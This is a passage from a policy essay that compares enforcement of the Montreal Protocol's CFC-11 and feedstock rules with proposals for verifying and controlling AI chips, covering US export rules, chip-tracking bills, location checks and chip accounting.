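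Because of this foam, the 2019 figures can't show whether production had ended. Emissions that year were between 2 and 24 Gg above what Montzka's team expected from the old bank. If the new foam leaked at 3 per cent a year, like the bank as a whole, a new bank of 90 Gg would release 2.7 Gg a year and one of 725 Gg would release 22 Gg. Foam already made could therefore explain the whole excess. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates of the new bank come from the same excess emissions. Continued production at fewer factories would fit the measurements equally well.

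The damage to the ozone layer should be small if production stays low. Chipperfield's team calculated that the extra emissions up to 2019 would delay the return of ozone to its 1980 level by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. Gas leaking from the new foam will add to the delay. According to NOAA, the total effect on chlorine in the atmosphere should stay below 60 ppt. If emissions had continued at their 2002–2016 average, they would have added 300 ppt by 2100.

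### The part of the rise that nobody located

Eastern China accounts for 60 ± 40 per cent of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions and 60 ± 30 per cent of the later fall. On the central estimates, emissions outside eastern China fell by about 7 Gg a year, but scientists have not identified where. Hu and colleagues traced most of the rise to Asia, but their evidence was too weak to divide it among regions outside eastern China.

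Eastern China's emissions were already lower in 2018, but the global total had not changed. If both estimates are right, emissions elsewhere must have risen that year before falling in 2019. Montzka and colleagues also found that eastern China contributed a smaller share of the excess after 2015 than before. Foam makers or their suppliers may have moved from Shandong and Hebei to places outside the stations' range. But the errors in these estimates are large enough that there may have been no shift.

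Another hint comes from CFC-12, whose global emissions fell by about 13 Gg (38 ± 15 per cent) from 2018 to 2019, to 21 ± 7 Gg. Eastern China can't explain much of this drop, because its CFC-12 emissions had already fallen in about 2016, and all the changes in eastern Asia since 2010 came to less than 5 Gg a year. The drop would make sense if producers in another region had also stopped making both CFC-11 and CFC-12. Part of it could also be an error, because estimates of global CFC-12 emissions are uncertain by 4 to 10 Gg in any one year.

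The unlocated emissions fell at roughly the same time as eastern China's, so the two declines may have had a common cause. The sources may have been in other parts of China, where the national inspections also applied, or foam makers abroad may have depended on Chinese CFC-11. Both explanations are guesses until someone measures the air closer to the possible sources.

### Measurements since 2019

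Later measurements show no sign of a new rise, though they are less complete. NOAA's estimate of global CFC-11 emissions for 2020, 36 to 58 Gg, is in line with 2019, but the range is too wide to show a further fall. In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat the continuing decline as evidence of a successful phase-out. Since factories usually make CFC-12 and CFC-11 together, this is mildly reassuring about CFC-11 too.

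Carbon tetrachloride emissions are harder to interpret. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates them at 7.6 ± 1.7 Gg a year, based on about 12,000 air samples from two sites in the region. That is between the 6 Gg a year of 2011–2012 and the 10 Gg a year when illegal production was high, and its margin of error overlaps with both. The study links the emissions to makers of chemicals and general-purpose machinery, so they may be unrelated to CFC-11.

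*A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports that emissions of HCFC-141b, the legal blowing agent whose price had driven some foam makers to CFC-11, rose again in those years. Some of those companies may have gone back to it after the inspections. Foam made when HCFC-141b was most popular may also have begun reaching the end of its life, which would raise emissions even if manufacturers' purchases hadn't changed.

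### The gap in HFC-23

Comparing what governments report with what scientists measure exposed the CFC-11 emissions. It has also revealed an even larger relative gap for HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22. HFC-23 does not harm the ozone layer, but the Protocol counts one tonne of it as equivalent to 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment requires Parties to destroy it as far as practicable.

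Measured emissions of HFC-23 were about 14,200 tonnes in 2023, but governments' reports implied 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes. The difference of 10,500 to 12,600 tonnes would warm the climate about as much as 155 to 185 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

This comparison is simpler than the one for CFC-11. People use very little HFC-23, so there is hardly any bank to complicate it. The gas also stays in the air for more than 200 years, so almost everything emitted in a year is still there at the end of it. Scientists can therefore calculate emissions from the yearly increase in concentration, and an error in the assumed lifetime makes little difference.

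The most likely explanations therefore involve the factories. Some may release HFC-23 that they report destroying, or make more HCFC-22 than governments know about. Other chemical processes may also produce HFC-23. Scientists have also considered whether it forms in the air when newer refrigerants (HFOs and HCFOs) break down. EFCTC, an industry group for fluorocarbon producers, argues that this source contributed less than 17 tonnes in 2022. The group has an interest in a low figure, but even a source 100 times as large would not explain the whole gap.

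The Parties have known about the HFC-23 discrepancy for years. According to the Ozone Secretariat, at their meeting in Kigali in November 2026 they encouraged governments to voluntarily share emissions estimates based on air measurements, and asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for more analysis. CFC-11 emissions, by contrast, had fallen sharply within about 18 months of the first paper. Publishing evidence of a discrepancy is evidently not enough to end it. One difference is that producing CFC-11 for foam was plainly illegal, while a government can argue about how much HFC-23 it is practicable to destroy.

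### Leaks from permitted production

Factories can also release large amounts of ozone-depleting gas without breaking the treaty, because the Protocol's limits do not cover ozone-depleting substances used as feedstock. In the 1990s, the Parties' experts estimated that well-run plants lost about 0.5 per cent of their feedstock, and expected feedstock production to decline.

Neither expectation held. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* that feedstock use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. They estimate that 3.6 per cent is typically lost, with 2.5 per cent escaping during production, 0.5 per cent during distribution and 0.6 per cent when a factory converts the chemical into something else. For carbon tetrachloride, the total is 4.3 per cent. A factory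 that uses 100,000 tonnes of it would be responsible for about 4,300 tonnes of emissions, where the negotiators would have expected 500.

Part of the growth is a side effect of the Kigali Amendment. Manufacturers need carbon tetrachloride to make HFOs, which replace the HFCs that the amendment restricts. Demand for plastics used in electric car batteries is raising production of another feedstock, HCFC-142b.

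Reimann and colleagues projected the amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere over the middle latitudes under three scenarios. That amount recovers on a different schedule from ozone itself.

| Losses from feedstock | Return to the 1980 level of chlorine and bromine |
|---|---|
| Continue at today's rates | 2073 (2072–2077) |
| Fall to 0.5 per cent from 2024 | 2066 |
| Stop completely from 2024 | 2065 |

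Continued feedstock leaks at today's rates would delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years, with a range of six to eleven. That is several times the delay from the illegal CFC-11 emissions up to 2019. Most of this delay could be avoided without banning any feedstock, because reducing leaks to 0.5 per cent would achieve almost as much as eliminating them. The main uncertainty is how fast production grows. If production of every feedstock kept growing until 2050 as it did in the past decade, the delay would be well over ten years.

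A projected recovery date can also change because scientists revise their methods. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* notes that the projected return of chlorine and bromine to the 1980 level moved from 2049 in a 2006 report to 2066 in the 2022 assessment. Changes in modelling assumptions explain some of the delay, as do unexpected emissions and leaks from feedstock and old equipment.

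The first evidence for the higher leak rates came from dividing measured emissions by the production that governments report. If reported production were 100,000 tonnes and 3,600 tonnes reached the air, the leak rate would appear to be 3.6 per cent. If actual production were 120,000 tonnes, the true rate would be 3 per cent, and underreporting would explain the difference. TEAP separately reached 3.6 per cent by adding up losses at each stage, so the estimate does not rest on the reports alone. Still, *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* points to growing unreported production of CFCs, both as feedstock and as by-products of making HFCs.

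The exemption also makes illegal production harder to detect. Carbon tetrachloride escaping from a secret CFC-11 plant is indistinguishable from that leaking from a legal HFO plant nearby. As legal use grows, an extra few thousand tonnes a year from illegal producers would stand out less.

### Where there are no stations

NOAA and AGAGE measured the global decline in CFC-11 at only 13 remote sites. Chipperfield and colleagues could give regional estimates for eastern Asia, the United States, Australia, India and Europe, but they note that relatively few regions have the downwind measurements needed to locate a source.

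If illegal production on the scale of eastern China's began in a part of Africa or South America with no monitoring station nearby, the extra 7 Gg a year would appear only in the global total. That total has an error of about 5 Gg in any one year, even if the assumed atmospheric lifetime of CFC-11 is exactly right. Scientists would probably need several years to be sure of the increase, and might then know only which hemisphere it came from. The part of the last rise that was not traced to a location was about this size.

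The Parties have been trying to fill these gaps since the CFC-11 case. In 2021 they asked the secretariat and their scientific advisers to work out where new stations should go and how to pay for them. A trust fund under the Vienna Convention supports some of this work, and its advisory committee reported on progress to the November 2026 meeting.

The governments there discussed adding monitoring stations in regions with little coverage, particularly in the Global South. They also discussed who would run and pay for the stations, share the data and accept liability. They agreed the matter was important but not on the operating arrangements for potential host countries, so they adopted no decision. Separate talks on better licensing, reporting and action against illegal trade also ended without agreement and will continue in 2027.

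The dispute over hosting is understandable, because a new station may produce evidence against the host's own industry or a neighbour's, and a government will want to know beforehand who can publish the results. This problem did not arise with the stations that traced the CFC-11 to eastern China, because South Korea and Japan were already running them when the emissions began.

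## What carries over to rules on AI chips

Some proposals for governing AI contain a rule much like Article 4, with chips in place of CFCs. The closest match is a draft treaty that would stop its parties from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Under it, parties could sell AI chips and the machines for making them to one another, but not to non-parties.

Under the draft, governments would normally approve chip sales between Parties, because inspectors would monitor the chips. Sales of chip-making machines would get no such presumption of approval. A state that withdrew could use most of the AI chips it had bought for only a few years, but if it had built up a chip industry while it was a Party, it could supply itself for much longer. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips in Party states over the internet, though the drafters note that Parties could ban this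 too.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a wider trade ban. An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies, as meeting minimum standards for civilian AI. Governments could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Certification would depend on a state's conduct, much like the Protocol's exemption for non-parties that comply with its rules.

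Trager and colleagues also suggest making application of the trade bans a condition of certification. Governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, whereas international rules normally require joint action to be enforced. Article 4 has a similar effect because it obliges each Party to apply the ban.

### American law in December 2026

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, so US export rules affect buyers almost everywhere. These rules require exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to certain places or customers. No US law yet requires the chips to have a certified safety or verification feature.

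The newest control is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control office. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Three parts matter here:

- Exporters need a licence to supply overseas data centres that rent out significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
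- They also need one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the required reports are made.
- The Commerce Department will consider penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and new licence requirements.

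Data centres that already rent more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to comply, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026).

Congress may soon go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making machines and give allied governments 150 days to align their controls. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips after export. None was law on 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

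The Chip Security Act comes closest to a hardware mandate. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, but not for those that stay in the United States. Officials would use the mechanism to check whether anyone had diverted the chips. It could be hardware, firmware or software, but periodic audits at the buyer's site would also qualify, so the department could carry out the law without changing any chips.

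Nvidia has started to track chips before any law requires it. On 30 November it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that verifies the chips' location and identity. The tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

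American chip controls have a different purpose from the Montreal ban. A state shut out of the CFC trade could regain access by joining the Protocol or complying with it. The United States is trying to keep its best chips from China, and does not offer them in return for inspections or certified hardware. We can therefore learn from the American controls whether governments can track chips, but little about whether a ban would persuade states to join a treaty.

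### Whether a chip ban would make joining worthwhile

A few companies controlled the supply of CFCs. Only 15 companies made ozone-depleting chemicals when concern about the ozone hole began, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and probably makes most AI chips in two or three plants. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

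It is also much harder to start producing advanced chips than CFC-11. Investigators found equipment for making CFC-11 in a workshop behind a seafood processor, and nobody could make an advanced chip in a workshop like that.

Because chip supply is so concentrated, the main suppliers have to join a treaty first. In Barrett's model, every country trades equally with every other, so the pressure on outsiders grows steadily with membership. With chips, nearly all the pressure would come from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Without them, even fifty members could not deprive anyone of chips. A chip treaty's entry into force should therefore depend on members' share of production, as the Protocol's depended partly on their share of consumption.

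It also gives each major supplier a near-veto. Taiwan could not join the Protocol and probably could not join a chip treaty either. Governments could put chip rules into their trade agreements with Taiwan, as several did with ozone commitments, but China could object to any agreement that treated Taiwan as a state.

A country with no chip industry would lose a lot by staying outside the agreement, and would lose more each year as its existing chips fell behind. But its companies could still rent chips abroad unless the ban also covered rental. The American rule of November 2026 is meant to close this gap. CFCs did not pose this problem because a refrigerator has to be in the same place as the food it cools.

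A ban would hurt the suppliers too. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in a recent quarter from less advanced chips sold in China, and ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from there, Faisal reports. By Barrett's argument about leakage, the threat could still be believable if AI companies in member states would otherwise lose business to unregulated competitors using imported chips. But the ban would protect AI developers, while chip makers would lose sales. DuPont could expect to replace its lost CFC sales with sales of substitutes, but a chip maker would have nothing to sell to a country under a complete ban. Nvidia already lobbied in 2025 to remove an earlier chip measure from the defence bill.

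Customs officers should be able to recognise an AI chip by its large high-bandwidth memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. Telling a certified chip from an uncertified one would be harder. If the two differed only in their firmware, they would look the same, and someone would have to switch the chip on and check a cryptographic signature. Governments could avoid most of this work by checking chips at the few plants that package and test them.

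A ban on goods made with the help of AI would face the same problem that defeated the ban on goods made with CFCs. Inspectors couldn't tell from a car whether it was designed with an uncertified AI system, so the import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would probably have to rely on suppliers' paperwork.

The cost of compliance depends on what the certified feature does, and a location check may be cheap. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in the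 bill and nothing in writing from Nvidia. However, Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement two weeks after his account appeared, which makes the account easier to believe.

A feature that enforced limits on training AI models would be far more expensive, even if the hardware cost nothing. A country with leading AI companies might have to give up much of what it expected to earn from them. In Barrett's model, a country never gains by joining if compliance costs more than the trade at stake. A chip ban is therefore much more likely to succeed if the mandate is narrow.

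### What a fund would pay for

The Multilateral Fund pays the extra cost of complying with the Protocol, so a similar fund for chips might pay for the certified feature, a national registry and trained inspectors. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation could monitor companies for states that want this, which would spare poorer governments from building their own inspectorates. They also want that organisation or a separate body to share safe AI technology and its benefits.

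Replacing old chips would be much more expensive. If a country had 100,000 uncertified chips and each replacement cost $30,000, the total would be $3 billion. By comparison, governments had contributed only $5 billion to the Multilateral Fund by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center. A promise to replace chips could also encourage countries to buy uncertified ones first, just as some countries built up CFC capacity to claim more compensation. To prevent this, a chip fund would need an early cut-off date for eligible purchases.

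Money is unlikely to attract China as it did in 1991, because China has leading AI companies and could afford the feature. Access to advanced chips might attract it more, and the draft treaty offers this to its Parties. But the United States would have to reverse its current policy and accept that chips under inspection in China are safer than chips China makes itself.

### The case for a narrow mandate

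Chip production is concentrated, which could give a mandate an advantage that the Protocol never had. Thousands of foam makers had to change their recipes, and each could secretly change back. If a few factories put a verification feature into every AI chip, nearly all new chips would have it, including those sold to buyers whose governments had shown no interest in the feature. China used a similar bottleneck after the CFC-11 discovery by posting supervisors at the few producers of carbon tetrachloride.

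Most countries would also have little reason to refuse a location check. A government with no chip industry and no plans to build superintelligence would give up almost nothing by accepting one, and would keep its access to the best chips. Chips need replacing every few years, so a state that joined to obtain them would have to stay a member to get new ones, whereas a ban on CFC trade lost much of its force once a country had switched to substitutes.

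The chip industry would not necessarily oppose a mandate that applied to everyone. A designer that added the feature alone might lose customers to a competitor that did not, but a common rule removes this risk. Some customers may welcome the feature if it gets them licences sooner. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells AI hardware in Malaysia, told Martin that the new American rules add delay, but that his company would readily adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped customers get approval.

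### Rival supply chains, military value and better software

The argument above assumes that nobody builds a second supply chain. India and China could make their own CFCs, and the trade ban was not enough to bring either of them into the Protocol. A chip ban gives a large excluded country a strong reason to make its own chips, which it could then also sell to other non-parties. The MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking machines would slow this down, but might also make the country more determined. When US lawmakers moved to add the three bills to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

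CFCs were also a declining technology by the time most states joined, so a company considering a new CFC factory in 1992 had to expect its markets to disappear. Companies considering new AI chip factories can expect demand to grow, even if a treaty limits their sales to non-parties.

Military value may be an even greater obstacle. A state might become more powerful by being the last one free to build the most capable AI, whereas no state gained power by being the last to use CFC-11. The gain from staying out would rise with every country that joined. In the earlier ten-country example, suppose this gain is 1 when no other country has joined and rises by 1 with each new member. A country that joins loses this gain and its trade with the countries still outside, which together always equal 10. A country that stays out loses its trade with members, which is at most 9, so it does better by staying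 out however many others have joined.

Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their system because they expect progress on arms control to be slower. That makes the civilian rules easier to accept, but a government could then buy chips for its armed forces and use them for work those rules forbid.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) challenges the value of controlling chips at all. It argues that developers increasingly improve AI through more efficient algorithms and better model design, which weakens chip suppliers' leverage. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals despite the export controls.

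The DeepSeek example is weaker than it first appears. Chatham House accepts that the controls probably limited Chinese companies' computing resources, and DeepSeek might have achieved more with better chips. Efficient software also helps the developers that have the most chips. But if the same result requires fewer chips each year, a ban harms outsiders less and inspectors have to find ever smaller hidden stocks. A mandate that worked well at first could then become inadequate even if everyone complied.

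Chatham House also criticises American policy as unsteady. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted access to American chips, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, before it was enforced. The Trump administration later relaxed controls on Nvidia's H200 chip and put a 25 per cent tariff on it, while Congress pushed for tighter limits. Foreign governments would struggle to believe a threat that might not outlast an election. The Montreal Protocol set dates for its trade bans in the treaty text, so a new government could not easily drop them.

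### Detecting violations without air samples

CFC-11 escapes into air that anyone can sample, so instruments in South Korea and Japan could measure emissions from China without China's permission. Computation leaves no comparable trace in the environment, so a chip treaty would need evidence from factories, data centres and people.

The table lists the main kinds of evidence. The comparisons with CFC-11 and the uses of power data and informants are inferences. The other methods appear in the proposals named in the last column.

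| Evidence | Counterpart for CFC-11 | What it can miss | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from chip and memory plants | Output of carbon tetrachloride producers | Plants outside the treaty, or false records | Draft superintelligence treaty |
| Chip registries and location checks | Trade licences and customs records | Chips that nobody registered | Trager and colleagues, Chip Security Act |
| Electricity use | None as direct | What the chips are computing | Inference |
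| Inspections | Visits to foam factories | Chips that someone moves beforehand | Chip Security Act |
| Informants | EIA's interviews and the producers' hotline | Sites where few people know the truth | Inference |

The most demanding location check in the Chip Security Act uses "pings". In a typical version, a server at a known location sends a message to the chip and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

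A ping can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but sometimes not whether it is in Malaysia or Singapore. It is far more precise than the atmospheric inversions, which traced CFC-11 only to a province or group of provinces. But the inversions covered every source upwind of a station, including secret ones, while a ping covers only chips that are switched on, connected and set up to answer. When a chip stops answering, inspectors can't tell from that alone whether it has broken, been put into storage or been smuggled.

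Electricity use could help reveal an unregistered site. If each chip, with its cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 kilowatts, ten thousand chips would draw 15 megawatts, which a power company would notice. But ordinary cloud computing also uses a lot of electricity, and the meter reading would be the same for certified and uncertified chips.

Inspectors would therefore have to visit, and the CFC-11 case suggests that surprise is important. Staff at one foam factory said they hid materials after tip-offs, while an unannounced visit caught the Minghe Company. Rehman criticizes the Chip Security Act for mentioning "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. The Commerce Department could add that requirement in its regulations.

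Competitors could also be useful informants. Chinese makers of legal refrigerants offered rewards for reports of illegal CFC-11, and a cloud company that paid for certified chips would have a reason to report a cheaper rival that used uncertified chips. Data-centre engineers and electricians might know more, but they would need protection from their employers and sometimes from their governments. A secret site run by a state would be much harder to expose this way than one run by a company.

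### A balance of chips

Scientists discovered the new CFC-11 by comparing what entered and left the atmosphere. Inspectors could try a similar calculation for chips:

missing chips = chips made − chips located − chips retired

A factory makes many chips on each silicon wafer, and some are faulty. The share that work is called the yield. If factories process 100,000 wafers with 60 chips on each, a yield of 70 per cent gives 4.2 million working chips, and a yield of 71 per cent gives 60,000 more. An error of one percentage point in the estimated yield could therefore hide enough chips for a large data centre.

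The next table continues the example. All its figures are invented. The second column of errors assumes that factories give every chip a serial number and enter it in a registry, a measure that Trager and colleagues recommend exploring.

| | Chips | Error without registry | Error with registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 4,200,000 | ±60,000 | ±5,000 |
| Located | 3,500,000 | ±35,000 | ±10,000 |
| Retired | 640,000 | ±32,000 | ±5,000 |
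| Missing | 60,000 | ±76,000 | ±12,000 |

If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. Without a registry, it is larger than the 60,000 missing chips, so the apparent gap could easily be a counting mistake. If inspectors required a gap of at least twice the error before making an accusation, about 153,000 chips, or 3.6 per cent of production, would have to be missing. With the registry, the threshold would be only about 24,000, well below the 60,000 missing.

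Chips have serial numbers, which gives inspectors an advantage over atmospheric scientists, who cannot trace a molecule of CFC-11 to its factory. With a registry, inspectors can identify which chips are missing and who bought them, instead of only estimating how many are missing. But the registry depends on accurate factory records. If a manager reports working chips as faulty and sells them, those chips never enter the registry, and inspectors who rely on its small margin of error will be overconfident.

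Memory sales records offer a check on this. If each AI chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, 60,000 hidden chips would need 480,000 stacks, so memory makers' sales should exceed what the declared chips need. Investigators used carbon tetrachloride in a similar way to judge where large-scale CFC-11 production was possible. The draft treaty's notes suggest monitoring the production of memory and logic chips, packaging, testing and server assembly. A false figure at one stage would then have to match the records at all the others to go unnoticed.

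Changes in the number of missing chips may be more reliable than the total. If inspectors overestimate the yield by the same amount every year and production is steady, they will wrongly count about the same number of chips as missing each year. A sudden rise would then suggest diversion even if nobody knew the true total. The CFC-11 estimates had the same advantage.

Even a perfect balance would leave out a rival supply chain whose government withheld its records. It also wouldn't show what a located chip was doing, so a company could use registered chips for forbidden work. Preventing that would require a feature that verifies the computation itself, which is much harder than verifying a location.

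### Chips already sold

A rule that required certification only for new chips would leave many uncertified chips in use. Those chips resemble the CFC-11 still held in old foam, which the Protocol's limits do not cover. This comparison is an inference, and the two stocks differ in ways that mostly make the chips less of a problem.

A stock of uncertified chips would lose its importance much faster than a bank of CFC-11. Suppose there are 3 million such chips when a mandate starts, and owners retire a quarter of those remaining each year. After five years, about 710,000 would be left, or 24 per cent. A bank of CFC-11 leaking 3 per cent a year would still hold 86 per cent of its gas. But the danger from chips is greatest at the beginning, so a long delay before a mandate starts would be harmful. Companies could also stock up during the delay, like the countries that raised CFC production before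 the Protocol.

Owners can also add some protections to chips they already have, whereas nobody can change the gas in an insulating panel. Nvidia's tracking tool is software, and the Chip Security Act would accept software or firmware. The bill's wording covers re-exports of chips and transfers within a foreign country, so it could apply to an old chip when it changed hands, but it would not apply to one that stayed where it was.

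Old stock also makes violations harder to recognise. Dealers could pass off new uncertified chips as old ones, much as smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, unless inspectors could check serial numbers and production dates. Sellers could also export used uncertified chips to poorer countries, as happened with used refrigerators. A chip treaty could require sellers to add a tracking feature to these chips before export.

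### Exempt uses

The Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up as feedstock, and leaks from this exempt production may now delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. Rules on chips already have exemptions too. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not require the new data-centre licence for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that online shops and social media show their users. It considers these systems a smaller threat to national security.

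The parallel with feedstock is again an inference. A data centre might switch chips from recommending videos to training an AI model, much as a chemical company could divert feedstock without moving it off the site. Neither a chip count nor a location check would detect the change in how the chips are used.

Exempt uses can also grow, as feedstock use did. Governments could limit this risk for chips by giving each exemption an expiry date and requiring companies to report exempt computing separately. Separate figures for feedstock helped scientists compare reported production with measured emissions.

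The same comparison isn't possible for computing, because there is no outside measurement to check the reports against. Inspectors would need the data centre's own records, or chips that let them verify what kind of work had been done. Until such chips exist, an exemption for small numbers of chips would be easier to check than one for particular uses.
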